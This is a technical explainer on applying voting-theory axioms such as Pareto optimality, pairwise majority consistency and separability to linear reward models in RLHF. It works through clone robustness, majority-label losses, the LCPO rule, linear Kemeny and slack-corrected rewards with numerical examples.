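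Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't affect the outcome in this way. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to responses that are only nearly identical. A method is robust to approximate clones if, when a new response is close enough to an existing one in feature space, two things hold:

- The two responses receive nearly the same reward.
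- The rewards of all the existing responses barely change.

The definition assumes enough data that the observed win rates for every pair match the population's. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust under this definition.

Classical voting rules are not an easy replacement. Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are independent of exact clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, shows that with four or more candidates, none of these rules keeps this property in general if any share of voters, however small, ranks another candidate between the clones. In data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small-group deliberations, the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less often removing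 one of them changed the winner, so the worst cases may be uncommon.

Procaccia and colleagues instead keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change its weights. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the share of a chosen region of feature space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss on a comparison of y with y′ by w(y) · w(y′), and the penalty on each reward by w(y). For example, in the unit square the responses (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1), which gets a weight of 0.395, reduces the weight of the nearby response (1, 1) to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

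The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted share of wins, in which an opponent in a crowded region counts for less. Suppose the four copies of b in the example share the weight that b had alone, so that a, c and the group of copies all have equal weight. The fit then puts b first again.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. The theorem assumes that each annotator's reward changes at a limited rate as the features change, and that annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise, so they are almost indifferent between near-copies. Annotators with linear rewards satisfy the first condition if their vectors have bounded length. The theorem does not cover a linear fit, however, because its fitted reward is unrestricted, with a separate score for each response.

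They also tested the method with neural networks on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after they added near-copies. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same reward on both datasets. The test used one prompt and deliberately constructed copies, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the reference region, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as close.

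Clone weights reduce the influence of a comparison between two near-copies, while length normalisation increases it by stretching their tiny difference to full length. Normalising is right if the difference is a wrong digit in a dosage, but it amplifies noise if the difference is a synonym. The developer can't tell which it is from the distance between the near-copies or the direction of their difference, but could tell from whether annotators consistently agree.

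Clone weights do not fix the PO failure of a linear fit. In the four-candidate example, let a and b each have a third of the weight, and let c and c′ share the remaining third. As c′ moves closer to c, the fitted vector approaches (0.468, 0), the optimum for a, b and c alone. The fit still ranks c above c′, although every voter prefers c′ to c.

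## Rules that use only majority results

Even after the comparisons are reweighted or normalised, voters who disagree about a pair pull θ in opposite directions. Ge and colleagues try to remove this conflict by keeping only the majority's choice on each pair. This restores PMC for linear rewards, but they prove that no linear rule based only on majority results can satisfy PO.

### The majority-based loss

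The ordinary loss has one term for every voter on every pair. The majority-based loss has at most one term for each pair:

L_maj(θ) = Σ ℓ(r_θ(b) − r_θ(a)),

where the sum runs over the pairs in which more than half of the voters rank a above b. A tie contributes nothing. With unrestricted rewards and the logistic loss, this fit gives the Copeland ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.6) that, for linear rewards, a rule that minimises this loss satisfies PMC if ℓ is nondecreasing and ℓ(0) is greater than the infimum of ℓ.

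To prove this, suppose a majority ranking exists and some θ* produces it. We can subtract a constant from ℓ so that its lowest value is zero, which doesn't affect the fit. Under θ*, the majority's choice leads on every pair. Multiplying θ* by t multiplies each lead by t, so the total loss approaches zero as t grows. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair, and that pair alone adds at least ℓ(0) to the loss, whichever θ produces the ranking. The loss for any other ranking therefore can't approach zero, so the rule has to return the majority ranking.

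For the five-voter profile, the logistic version is

ln(1 + e^(θ₂−θ₁)) + ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln(1 + e^(−θ₂)).

The loss is 0.75 at θ = (2, 1) and about 0.0001 at θ = (20, 10). Any θ that produces a ranking other than a ≻ b ≻ c has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. The ordinary fit put b first here because the dissenting votes kept the norm of θ small.

The proof doesn't use convexity, so the theorem also covers a loss that counts the majorities that the reward reverses or ties. The proof does need ℓ to be nondecreasing, but the squared loss (1 + x)² isn't. It penalises any lead above 1, so scaling θ up eventually increases the loss. In the earlier four-candidate example, where all three voters rank c′ above its near-copy c, the squared loss on majority labels gives θ of about (0.49, 0.26). The reward of c′ is then 0.0036 below that of c, although a linear reward can match every majority.

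The guarantee also assumes that θ can grow without limit, but developers often penalise large parameters or stop training early. If we cap the length of θ in the same example, the logistic fit to majority labels still ranks c above c′ for caps below about 11.

### Nine candidates that defeat every such rule

In Peter Fishburn's classification of voting rules, summarised in *Voting Rules* (Endriss, 2024), a C1 rule needs only the majority graph. This graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pairwise contest. Minimising the majority-based loss is a C1 rule if it always breaks ties between equally good rankings in the same way.

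Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.7 shows that every C1 linear rule fails PO. A C1 linear rule that satisfied PO would also satisfy PMC. When the majority ranking is feasible, a profile in which every voter submits that ranking has the same majority graph as the actual profile, so a C1 rule returns the same output for both. PO would require that output to be the majority ranking.

The proof extends the earlier example in which no linear reward could rank the majority's favourite first. It uses nine candidates with four features:

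- p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ lie one unit along each axis, so p₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0).
- q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ are their negatives, so q₂ = (0, −1, 0, 0).
- z = (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

Here too, no linear reward can put z first, because z's reward is at most 4/5 of the highest reward among the p and q candidates.

In the majority graph, candidate z beats all the others, and every p beats every q. The p candidates form a cycle, p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ p₄ ≻ p₁, and in their two remaining contests p₁ beats p₃ and p₂ beats p₄. The results among the q candidates are the reverse of these.

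Here are five linear voters who produce this graph and never rank p₁ first. Each of them gives z a reward of 0.32.

| Voters | θ | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) | p₂ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₃ ≻ p₄ |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2, 1, 0.1) | p₃ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₄ |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3, 1, 0.2) | p₃ ≻ z ≻ p₂ ≻ p₄ ≻ p₁ |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1) | p₄ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ |

The q candidates follow in the reverse of the voter's order for the p candidates. The first voter, for example, ends with q₄ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₁ ≻ q₂. Counting the votes confirms the graph:

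| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| z against p₁ | 5–0 |
| z against p₂ | 4–1 |
| z against p₃, and z against p₄ | 3–2 each |
| p₁ against p₂, p₂ against p₃, p₃ against p₄, p₄ against p₁ | 3–2 each |
| p₁ against p₃, and p₂ against p₄ | 3–2 each |
| z or any p against any q | 5–0 |

All five voters prefer z to p₁, because z is always second and p₁ is never first. An output that puts p₁ above z therefore violates PO on this profile.

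Ge and colleagues give a similar profile for each of the other p candidates. In the table below, "3, 2, 4, 1" means the voter ranks the p candidates in the order p₃, p₂, p₄, p₁, with z again second overall.

| Never first | Two voters | Two voters | One voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| p₃ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| p₄ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

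All four profiles have the same majority graph, so a C1 rule returns the same ranking for each. That ranking places some candidate above z. If it is one of the four p candidates, the rule violates PO on the profile in which that candidate is never first. If it is one of the q candidates, the rule violates PO on every profile, because every voter ranks z above all the q candidates.

The theorem guarantees a failure on at least one of the four profiles. A rule that ranked only p₃ above z could still respect unanimity on the other three. The logistic version of the majority-based loss fails on the profile worked through above. It gives p₁ and p₂ rewards of about 2.8 each and z only about 1.9, so it ranks p₁ above z even though all five voters prefer z to p₁.

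### A smaller example without a cycle

In the main text, Ge and colleagues describe the construction as a profile with a majority ranking that is not feasible. The graph in their appendix has no majority ranking, because p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ form a cycle. The proof is still correct because it never uses a majority ranking.

A smaller example does fit the description. Replace the four q candidates with a single candidate f = (−1, −1, −1, −1), and start from the ranking

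z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ p₄ ≻ f.

Pick one of the p candidates to leave alone. Each of three voters takes the starting ranking and moves a different one of the other three p candidates to the top. If we leave p₁ alone, the voters are:

- p₂ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₃ ≻ p₄ ≻ f
- p₃ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₄ ≻ f
- p₄ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ f

These are feasible, with the same kind of parameter vectors as before. At most one voter reverses any given pair, so the majority ranking is the starting ranking whichever candidate p we leave alone. But all three voters prefer z to p.

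Candidate z is a weighted average of the other five, with a weight of 0.24 on each p and 0.04 on f, so every feasible ranking puts at least one of them above z. As before, we can choose the profile in which every voter disagrees with that placement. Six candidates and three voters are therefore enough to prove the theorem, and the failure does not depend on Condorcet cycles.

### Why Copeland avoids the problem in ordinary elections

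In voting theory, when there are no ties, a *covers* b if a beats b and every candidate that b beats. If voters unanimously prefer a to b, then a covers b, a fact the earlier proof of PO for majority labels relied on. A majority graph therefore narrows down which majorities could be unanimous, though it doesn't record which ones are.

In an ordinary election, a C1 rule needs only the majority results. The Copeland rule ranks a above b whenever a covers b, because a then has more wins. The covering pairs include all the unanimous ones, so the rule respects those too without identifying which pairs are unanimous.

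Linear rewards can make it impossible to respect all the covering pairs. In the nine-candidate example, z covers the other eight candidates, but every feasible ranking places at least one of them above z. The graph doesn't show which of these reversals would overrule only a narrow majority, but the vote counts do. In the profile above, ranking p₃ or p₄ above z overrules three of the five voters, while ranking p₁ above z overrules all five.

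A candidate is Pareto optimal if the voters do not unanimously prefer some other candidate to it. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein proved in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (2015) that when only the majority results are available, the candidates that must be Pareto optimal are exactly those that no other candidate covers. In the nine-candidate example, only z is uncovered, so a C1 rule can be sure of a Pareto optimal winner only by choosing z, which a linear reward can't rank first.

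The linear theorem would be easy to prove if voters could submit any ranking. For any profile whose majority ranking is infeasible, we could replace every voter's ranking with that majority ranking. The graph would stay the same and every majority would be unanimous, so whatever the rule returned would violate PO. Ge and colleagues cannot use this argument because they allow voters to submit only feasible rankings. A feasible ranking that respects every unanimous preference then always exists, and the proof needs a separate profile for each candidate that the rule might place above z.

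### Datasets that keep only majority labels

The theorem applies to any training method that returns a linear reward and uses only majority labels. Changing the loss or training for longer cannot make such a method guarantee PO, because the labels don't contain the necessary information. The risk of violating PO arises only when no linear reward matches all the majorities. If one does, it also respects every unanimous preference, and the logistic fit to majority labels will find its ranking if θ can grow large enough.

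MultiPref, a public preference dataset, contains 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Its official binary label is the majority vote, which omits the difference between 4–0 and 3–1 votes. A developer can recover that difference from the individual judgments, which are also available.

This has not always been possible with other datasets. The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only the mean scores from five annotators, and a later update added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing annotator-level preferences. Mean scores contain more information than majority labels, but they don't show which pairs were unanimous either. A response that leads by 1 on average may lead by 1 with all five annotators, or it may lead by 2 with four and trail by 3 with the fifth.

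Many datasets contain too few judgments to show how large a majority is. With a single judgment per pair, a unanimous preference and a narrow majority can look identical. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed estimates of how far annotators disagree, so it could use only datasets with at least two independent judgments of each response. Many open datasets lack these, for instance because each annotator rates a different set of responses.

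Where several judgments exist for each pair, also recording whether the vote was unanimous is enough for the theorem not to apply. Nasipuri and colleagues record the unanimous pairs and the majority pairs as two separate sets, and Ge and colleagues' repair of the Copeland rule uses the same information. This information does not guarantee PO, since the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses the full vote counts and still fails PO.

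Unanimity among a few annotators is also weak evidence of unanimity in the population. If 84% of people prefer one response, four randomly chosen annotators will all choose it about half the time. A developer who treats every 4–0 vote as binding will impose many constraints that PO does not require, and linear rewards may be unable to satisfy them all. This sampling problem does not arise if the voters are three written principles, as Hollender and Kraiczy propose, because the three verdicts on a pair are the votes of the whole electorate. Keeping those verdicts requires only three labels per comparison instead of one.

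## Linear rules that satisfy both axioms

A linear rule that uses only majority results can't guarantee PO, but one that also takes into account which preferences are unanimous can satisfy both PO and PMC. Ge and colleagues construct such a rule, called *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (LCPO). It follows the Copeland ranking as far as linear rewards and unanimous preferences allow, giving priority to the top places.

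### Filling the ranking from the top

LCPO works as follows:

1. List the pairs on which all voters agree. From here on, consider only values of θ that rank these pairs as the voters do.
2. Go through the candidates in order of Copeland score, highest first. For each, use linear programming to test whether some θ ranks that candidate first. The first candidate to pass takes the top place.
3. Keep that place fixed and fill the next one from the remaining candidates in the same way, until the ranking is complete.

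A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties between equal scores. Once the top place is filled, some candidate can always take the next place, because every successful test finds a θ that ranks all the candidates. If the Copeland ranking is feasible, each candidate passes the test in turn and LCPO returns that ranking.

The earlier planar profile has an infeasible Copeland ranking. Its candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), f = (−1, −1) and c = (0, 0). The three voters submit a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ f, b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ f and f ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b. The Copeland scores are 3 for c, 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for f.

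| Place | Candidate tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | Fails, because r(c) is always the average of the other three rewards |
| 1 | a | Passes |
| 2 | c | Passes, for example with θ = (3, −1) |
| 3 | b | Passes with the same θ |

LCPO returns a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ f. This ranking contradicts the two voters who prefer c to a, but it agrees with the majority on the other five pairs, and no linear reward can agree with the majority on all six.

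### When the unanimity condition matters

The voters in this profile don't agree on any pair, so the first step had no effect. It never has an effect when there are two features and an odd number of voters. If every voter prefers some candidate x to another candidate y, the voters' vectors all lie in one half-plane and can be ordered by angle. For any two candidates, the voters who prefer one are at one end of this order and the rest are at the other, so the median voter is always in the majority. The majority ranking is therefore the median voter's ranking. This ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference, so LCPO returns it with or without the first step.

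With three features, the condition can change the outcome. Take p = (1, 0, 0), q = (0, 1, 0), s = (0, 0, 1), t = (−1, −1, −1) and z = (0, 0, 0), which is the average of the other four. The voters are:

- θ = (−1, 6, −2), with the ranking q ≻ z ≻ p ≻ s ≻ t
- θ = (−1, −2, 6), with the ranking s ≻ z ≻ p ≻ q ≻ t
- θ = (−1, −2, −3), with the ranking t ≻ z ≻ p ≻ q ≻ s

The Copeland ranking is z ≻ p ≻ q ≻ s ≻ t, but no linear reward can rank z strictly first. Without the unanimity condition, the result would be p ≻ z ≻ q ≻ s ≻ t, even though all three voters prefer z to p. LCPO therefore rejects p and tries q, which satisfies the condition, so it returns q ≻ z ≻ p ≻ s ≻ t. This ranking contradicts two of the three voters on z against q and on p against q, but it never contradicts all three.

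### Why the axioms hold

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies four axioms (Theorem 4.3). Some of the proofs depend more than others on the assumption that voters' rankings are feasible.

**Pareto optimality.** LCPO considers only θ that respect the unanimous preferences, so its output respects them too, provided such a θ exists. The assumption guarantees that one does, though a single voter with a feasible ranking is enough, since copying that voter's ranking satisfies PO. If no such θ exists, no candidate passes the test for first place and, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, LCPO returns nothing. This happens in the earlier example where voters unanimously prefer the medium-length response.

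**Pairwise majority consistency.** If a majority ranking exists, the candidates' Copeland scores are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0, so the Copeland ranking is the majority ranking. This ranking respects every unanimous preference, because unanimous voters are a majority. LCPO therefore returns it whenever it is feasible. This proof doesn't use the assumption about voters.

**Majority consistency.** A candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first beats all the others and has the highest Copeland score, so LCPO first tries to put that candidate on top. This succeeds because at least one voter submitted a ranking with the candidate on top, and that ranking is feasible by assumption. Without this assumption, the axiom can fail because the geometry might prevent the majority's favourite from coming first.

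**Winner monotonicity.** Suppose LCPO ranks a first, and then some voter moves a up.

- Candidate a's Copeland score can't fall and nobody else's can rise, so any candidate that LCPO now tries before a also came before a originally.
- No candidate was unanimously preferred to a, or a could not have come first. The move therefore leaves all the unanimous preferences in place, and can only add new ones with a on top. The constraints are at least as strict as before, so the candidates that failed then fail again.
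- The θ that put a first still works, because it ranks a above everyone.

So a stays first. The argument needs only that LCPO returned a ranking for the original profile, whether or not every voter was linear.

No linear rule can be Condorcet consistent, but LCPO satisfies a weaker version of the property. A candidate who beats all the others has the highest Copeland score, so LCPO ranks that candidate first whenever a linear reward can do so without reversing a unanimous preference.

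### The cost of computing it

When k candidates remain, LCPO tests at most k − 1 of them to fill the next place, because if those all fail, the last must pass. Each test is a linear program, so ranking m candidates takes at most m(m − 1)/2 programs. This is polynomial, but 1,000 candidates could require 499,500 programs. Ge and colleagues describe the programs as relatively small, and each has only d unknowns. But Nasipuri and colleagues note that each also has a constraint for every unanimous pair, and there may be hundreds of thousands of those. Their own method, which adds slack to the linear reward, solves only one program.

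A developer can sometimes avoid the long computation by using one linear program to test whether the whole Copeland ranking is feasible. If it is, LCPO outputs that ranking.

### Merging two groups can change the winner

LCPO fails separability. Ge and colleagues show this with seven candidates. The first group has five voters:

- a ≻ g ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f ≻ b ≻ c
- b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ e ≻ d ≻ g ≻ f
- b ≻ a ≻ e ≻ d ≻ f ≻ g ≻ c
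- c ≻ e ≻ f ≻ g ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d
- d ≻ c ≻ f ≻ g ≻ b ≻ e ≻ a

The second group has three:

- a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ f ≻ c ≻ g ≻ e
- b ≻ a ≻ e ≻ d ≻ c ≻ g ≻ f
- c ≻ a ≻ e ≻ b ≻ f ≻ g ≻ d

The Copeland scores are:

| Voters | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Group of three | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All eight | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

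If ties go to the earlier letter, both groups produce the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ f ≻ g, but b comes first in the ranking for the merged profile. Placing the candidates at seven unit vectors makes every ranking feasible, so LCPO gives the same results as Copeland.

This happens because Copeland scores ignore the size of each majority. In the group of five, b beats a by 4 to 1 but loses to both f and g by 3 to 2. The other three voters all prefer b to f and g, so b beats both when the groups merge. The merged result is hard to object to, since b then beats every other candidate. The result for the group of five is doubtful, because a wins although four of its voters prefer b.

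### Linear Kemeny

The linear version of the Kemeny rule returns the feasible ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. It is the loss-based rule that uses the error-count loss, which isn't convex, so the theorem about convex losses doesn't cover it.

Ge and colleagues prove that linear Kemeny satisfies PMC and separability. A majority ranking has the fewest possible disagreements on each pair, so if it is feasible, every other feasible ranking has more disagreements in total. Separability holds because the disagreements in two groups add up when the groups are merged, so a ranking that is best for each group is also best for both together. Another ranking can tie with it in the merged profile only if the two also tied in each group, so a fixed tie-breaking order selects the same ranking.

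Linear Kemeny can nevertheless overrule every voter. The counterexample has seven features, six voters and 20 candidates, arranged so that their order depends on seven comparisons between the components of θ:

- Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 when θ₁ > θ₂.
- Candidates 3, 4 and 5 come in that order when θ₂ > θ₃, and in reverse when θ₂ < θ₃. Candidate 4 lies halfway between the other two, so no other order is possible.
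- Five more groups of three work the same way, for θ₃ > θ₄ and so on up to θ₆ > θ₇, and finally for θ₇ > θ₁.

The seven inequalities can't all hold, since together they would make θ₁ greater than itself. Each voter violates exactly one of them. For example, θ = (2, 1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3) violates only θ₂ > θ₃. Each of the six voters reverses a different group of three, and all six prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2. The feature vectors range in length from 2,000,000 down to about 1, which makes all the voters agree on the order of the groups.

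Any feasible ranking must therefore reverse at least one group. If none were reversed, there would be 18 disagreements, because each group of three has one dissenter, who disagrees on three pairs. Reversing a group adds the following:

| Group reversed | Extra disagreements |
|---|---|
| Candidates 1 and 2 | 6 voters on 1 pair: 6 |
| Any group of three | 5 voters instead of 1, on 3 pairs: 12 |

Ranking candidate 2 above candidate 1 gives the fewest disagreements, 24 instead of 30. All six voters rank candidate 1 first, so the rule fails majority consistency as well as PO.

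Without the halfway candidates, each group of three would be a single pair. Reversing that pair would add only four disagreements, so the rule would respect the unanimous preference. As with near-duplicate responses, the result depends on how many comparisons happen to measure the same difference.

This failure also requires at least three features. With two, if the voters agree on at least one pair, the median voter's ranking minimizes disagreements on every pair at once, so reversing a unanimous preference could only increase the total number of disagreements.

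### Adding a unanimity condition to linear Kemeny

Restricting the rule to feasible rankings that respect unanimous preferences restores PO, but Ge and colleagues show that the restricted rule violates separability.

With the six voters above, the restricted rule must reverse one of the groups of three. All six options tie, so suppose it returns the ranking that reverses candidates 3, 4 and 5. In a second electorate of three voters, two submit that ranking, and the third prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1 but reverses nothing else. The ranking the two share is the majority ranking, so the rule returns it here too.

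When the electorates merge, only eight of the nine voters prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, so the unanimity constraint no longer applies. Reversing this pair now adds 7 disagreements, while reversing candidates 3, 4 and 5 adds 9. The rule therefore puts candidate 2 first despite the majority's preference, so it also fails majority consistency.

The example shows a weakness of adding PO as a separate constraint. The rule must follow a preference that all the voters share, but it may override that preference if even one voter dissents. LCPO also drops the constraint when someone dissents, but it still ranks the favourite of eight voters out of nine first because it satisfies majority consistency.

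### Leximax plurality and a comparison of the rules

Filling places from the top can adapt other voting rules to linear rewards. Ge and colleagues apply this method to plurality, which ranks candidates by how many voters put them first. *Leximax plurality* gives each place to the first candidate in that order who can feasibly take it.

The rule satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. The first two hold because the candidate with the most first places can always come first, since some voter submitted a ranking with that candidate on top. For separability, suppose both groups put y in a certain place, and x has more first places than y in the merged profile. Then x has more first places than y in at least one of the groups, so x was considered before y there and could not take the place. Feasibility depends only on the candidates' features and the places already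 filled, so x cannot take the place in the merged profile either.

Leximax plurality ignores everything below first place, however, so it fails both PMC and PO. Suppose every ranking is feasible. If two voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c, two submit c ≻ b ≻ a and one submits b ≻ a ≻ c, the majority ranking is b ≻ a ≻ c, but b has the fewest first places and finishes last, which violates PMC. If every voter submits a ≻ b ≻ c, neither b nor c has any first places, so a fixed tie-breaking order may put c above b, which violates PO.

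The table shows which axioms each rule satisfies when rewards are linear and voters' rankings are feasible. A dagger marks an entry that follows from a short argument rather than a published theorem, and a question mark means no source settles the matter.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit | No | No | No† | ? | ? |
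| Logistic fit to majority labels | No | Yes | ? | ? | No† |
| Leximax Copeland | No | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | No† |
| LCPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes† | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Yes | Yes† | No | Yes† | No |
| Leximax plurality | No† | No† | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both versions of Kemeny satisfy winner monotonicity because moving the winner up past k candidates removes k disagreements from the winning ranking and at most k from any other. The logistic fit to majority labels fails separability because it coincides with Copeland when the features allow any rewards, as they do in the seven-candidate example. The unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit is known to be monotone, but the proof doesn't cover linear rewards.

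None of these rules combines PO, PMC and separability. Ge and colleagues leave open which sets of axioms a linear rule can satisfy together.

### The information LCPO needs

LCPO requires the majority's choice on every pair and a list of the pairs on which all annotators agree, but real annotators judge only a few pairs each. Ge and colleagues respond to this problem in two ways.

One option is to estimate the majorities and unanimous preferences from a sample. This works well when a large majority prefers the same response, but badly when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people prefer a response, a developer needs about 270 annotators for the sample's majority to be right 95% of the time. Unanimity is even harder to establish. If 59 annotators all agree, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 95% of the population does.

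Sampling can also leave LCPO with no output. If each annotator ranks all the candidates linearly, the unanimous preferences in the sample are always compatible. But if different people judge different pairs, those preferences may conflict, as in the earlier example where three labels form a cycle and each counts as unanimous because it is the only label for its pair.

The single-question method that Ge and colleagues propose in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* helps with part of the problem. For each pair a and b, LCPO uses only the share of voters who accept the direction x_a − x_b, so one answer per voter is enough in principle, and the developer does not have to record who gave it. The method may still require a very large number of voters, since each pair needs its own estimate.

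The other reply is to fit a parameter vector to each voter's comparisons and use it to infer that voter's complete ranking. Ge and colleagues note that earlier systems did this, including the Moral Machine system and WeBuildAI, a framework for involving people in algorithmic governance. Every fitted ranking is feasible by construction, so LCPO always returns a result, an advantage they don't mention.

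When voters' vectors are estimated from data, LCPO's guarantees apply to the fitted voters, who may differ from the real ones. Moral Machine had about 14 comparisons per person for 23 features, too few to estimate much of each vector reliably, and the problem would be far worse for an embedding with hundreds of features. Many preference datasets also lack the annotator identifiers that LCPO requires. A developer who has a good vector for each voter could instead add the vectors up. The sum respects unanimity in every direction, so the main reason to prefer LCPO would be its majority guarantees.

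### Comparisons between prompts

LCPO can lose its majority guarantee if the developer counts only contests between responses to the same prompt, which are normally the only ones annotators judge.

Suppose the responses to one prompt are x = (0, 1) and y = (0, 0), and those to another are u = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1). Narrow majorities prefer x to y and u to w, and θ = (1, 1) ranks both pairs the same way. Responses x and u each have one win. If the tie-breaking order favours x, LCPO tests whether x can rank above all three other responses, including those to the other prompt. It can, but only when θ₁ is negative, and every such θ puts w above u. LCPO thus reverses a majority preference that it could have respected, because it ranks x against responses to a different prompt, although nobody asked for that comparison.

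In this case the developer could first use a linear program to test whether some θ agrees with all the majorities. If no θ does, the order in which LCPO processes the prompts still affects which majorities it overrides.

### From a ranking to a reward

LCPO returns a ranking, but training a language model requires a reward. Every θ in the ranking's cell produces the same order, and LCPO doesn't specify which one to use.

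The choice of θ affects how the reward ranks responses that nobody has judged. In the earlier near-copy example, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c′ = (−0.01, 0.005) and c = (0, 0), with two voters at (1, 4) and one at (−1, 0). LCPO returns the majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, which corrects the Bradley-Terry fit's reversal of c and c′. Both θ = (1, 3) and θ = (1, 8) produce this ranking. Suppose two new responses, d and e, have features that differ by d − e = (−3.5, 0.9). All three voters prefer d, two by 0.1 and the third by 3.5. With θ = (1, 8), d scores 3.7 higher than e, but with θ = (1, 3) it scores 0.8 lower, contradicting the unanimous preference. LCPO allows this because it guarantees PO only for the candidates in the data.

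The sizes of the rewards are just as loosely determined. The linear program that Ge and colleagues use to convert a ranking into a parameter vector requires a gap of at least 1 between neighbours in the ranking. In this example the smallest solution is θ = (1, 202), which separates a from b by 1 and b from c by 203. Strong optimisation would treat these two majorities very differently, although the voters split two to one on both pairs.

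A developer could instead choose the θ that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss within the cell. But the loss is convex, so if the ordinary fit lies outside the cell, the best θ lies on the cell's boundary, where some candidates tie. To avoid ties, the developer would have to decide how large a gap to require between candidates' rewards.

Halpern and colleagues say that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people beyond the annotators. LCPO's axioms cover none of these. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a language model that has them. Ge and colleagues present their work as a framework for understanding and comparing rules, and say they did not aim to outperform existing RLHF methods.

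## Relaxing linearity, and how often violations occur

LCPO returns nothing when no linear reward respects every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues handle such profiles by adding a correction to each candidate's reward. They also count how often linear rewards violate the axioms on real rankings, which the theorems alone cannot show.

### A correction for each candidate

The corrected reward of candidate c is

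r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c,

where the number ε_c, positive or negative, is the candidate's slack. This amounts to giving every candidate a private feature, so any ranking becomes possible, even with θ = 0. The aim is therefore to use as little slack as possible. A linear program chooses θ and the slacks to minimise the total Σ|ε_c|, subject to

r(a) − r(b) ≥ η

for every pair on which the axioms require a above b. The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties, and each component of θ must lie between −1 and 1.

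Suppose the short, medium and long responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and everyone ranks medium ≻ long ≻ short. The optimal solution is θ = η/2, with a slack of 1.5η for the medium response, which a linear reward cannot place first, and none for the other two. The short, medium and long responses get rewards of 0, 2η and η.

### Majority cycles

No reward can satisfy every majority in a Condorcet cycle, so the program has to drop some constraints. The simplest version drops all the majority constraints if there is any cycle and keeps only the unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues show that this can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, using an example with four candidates at 0, 1, 2 and 1.5 on a line. The fourth beats each of the others by two votes to one, but the first three form a cycle and no pair is unanimous. The program then has no constraints left, and θ = 1 with zero slack is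 optimal, although it ranks the third candidate first.

The main version drops fewer constraints. It orders the candidates by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drops only the majority results that contradict this order. When there are no ties, this is the Copeland order, and the number of dropped results is at most five times the minimum.

A unanimous preference always survives, because the preferred candidate has fewer losses, just as it has a higher Copeland score. A candidate who beats all the others has no losses, so its wins survive too. The corrected reward therefore satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which no purely linear rule can satisfy.

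Nasipuri and colleagues go too far in saying that this requires no assumptions about the voters or how the comparisons were collected. The argument about unanimous preferences needs every voter to rank all the candidates involved. In the earlier case of three single labels that form a cycle, no amount of slack can satisfy all three constraints.

### What the amount of slack measures

With θ = 0, slacks spaced η apart along the required ranking satisfy every constraint. For four candidates, the slacks are 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, and their absolute values sum to 4η. For m candidates, the sum is η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so the optimum never exceeds this.

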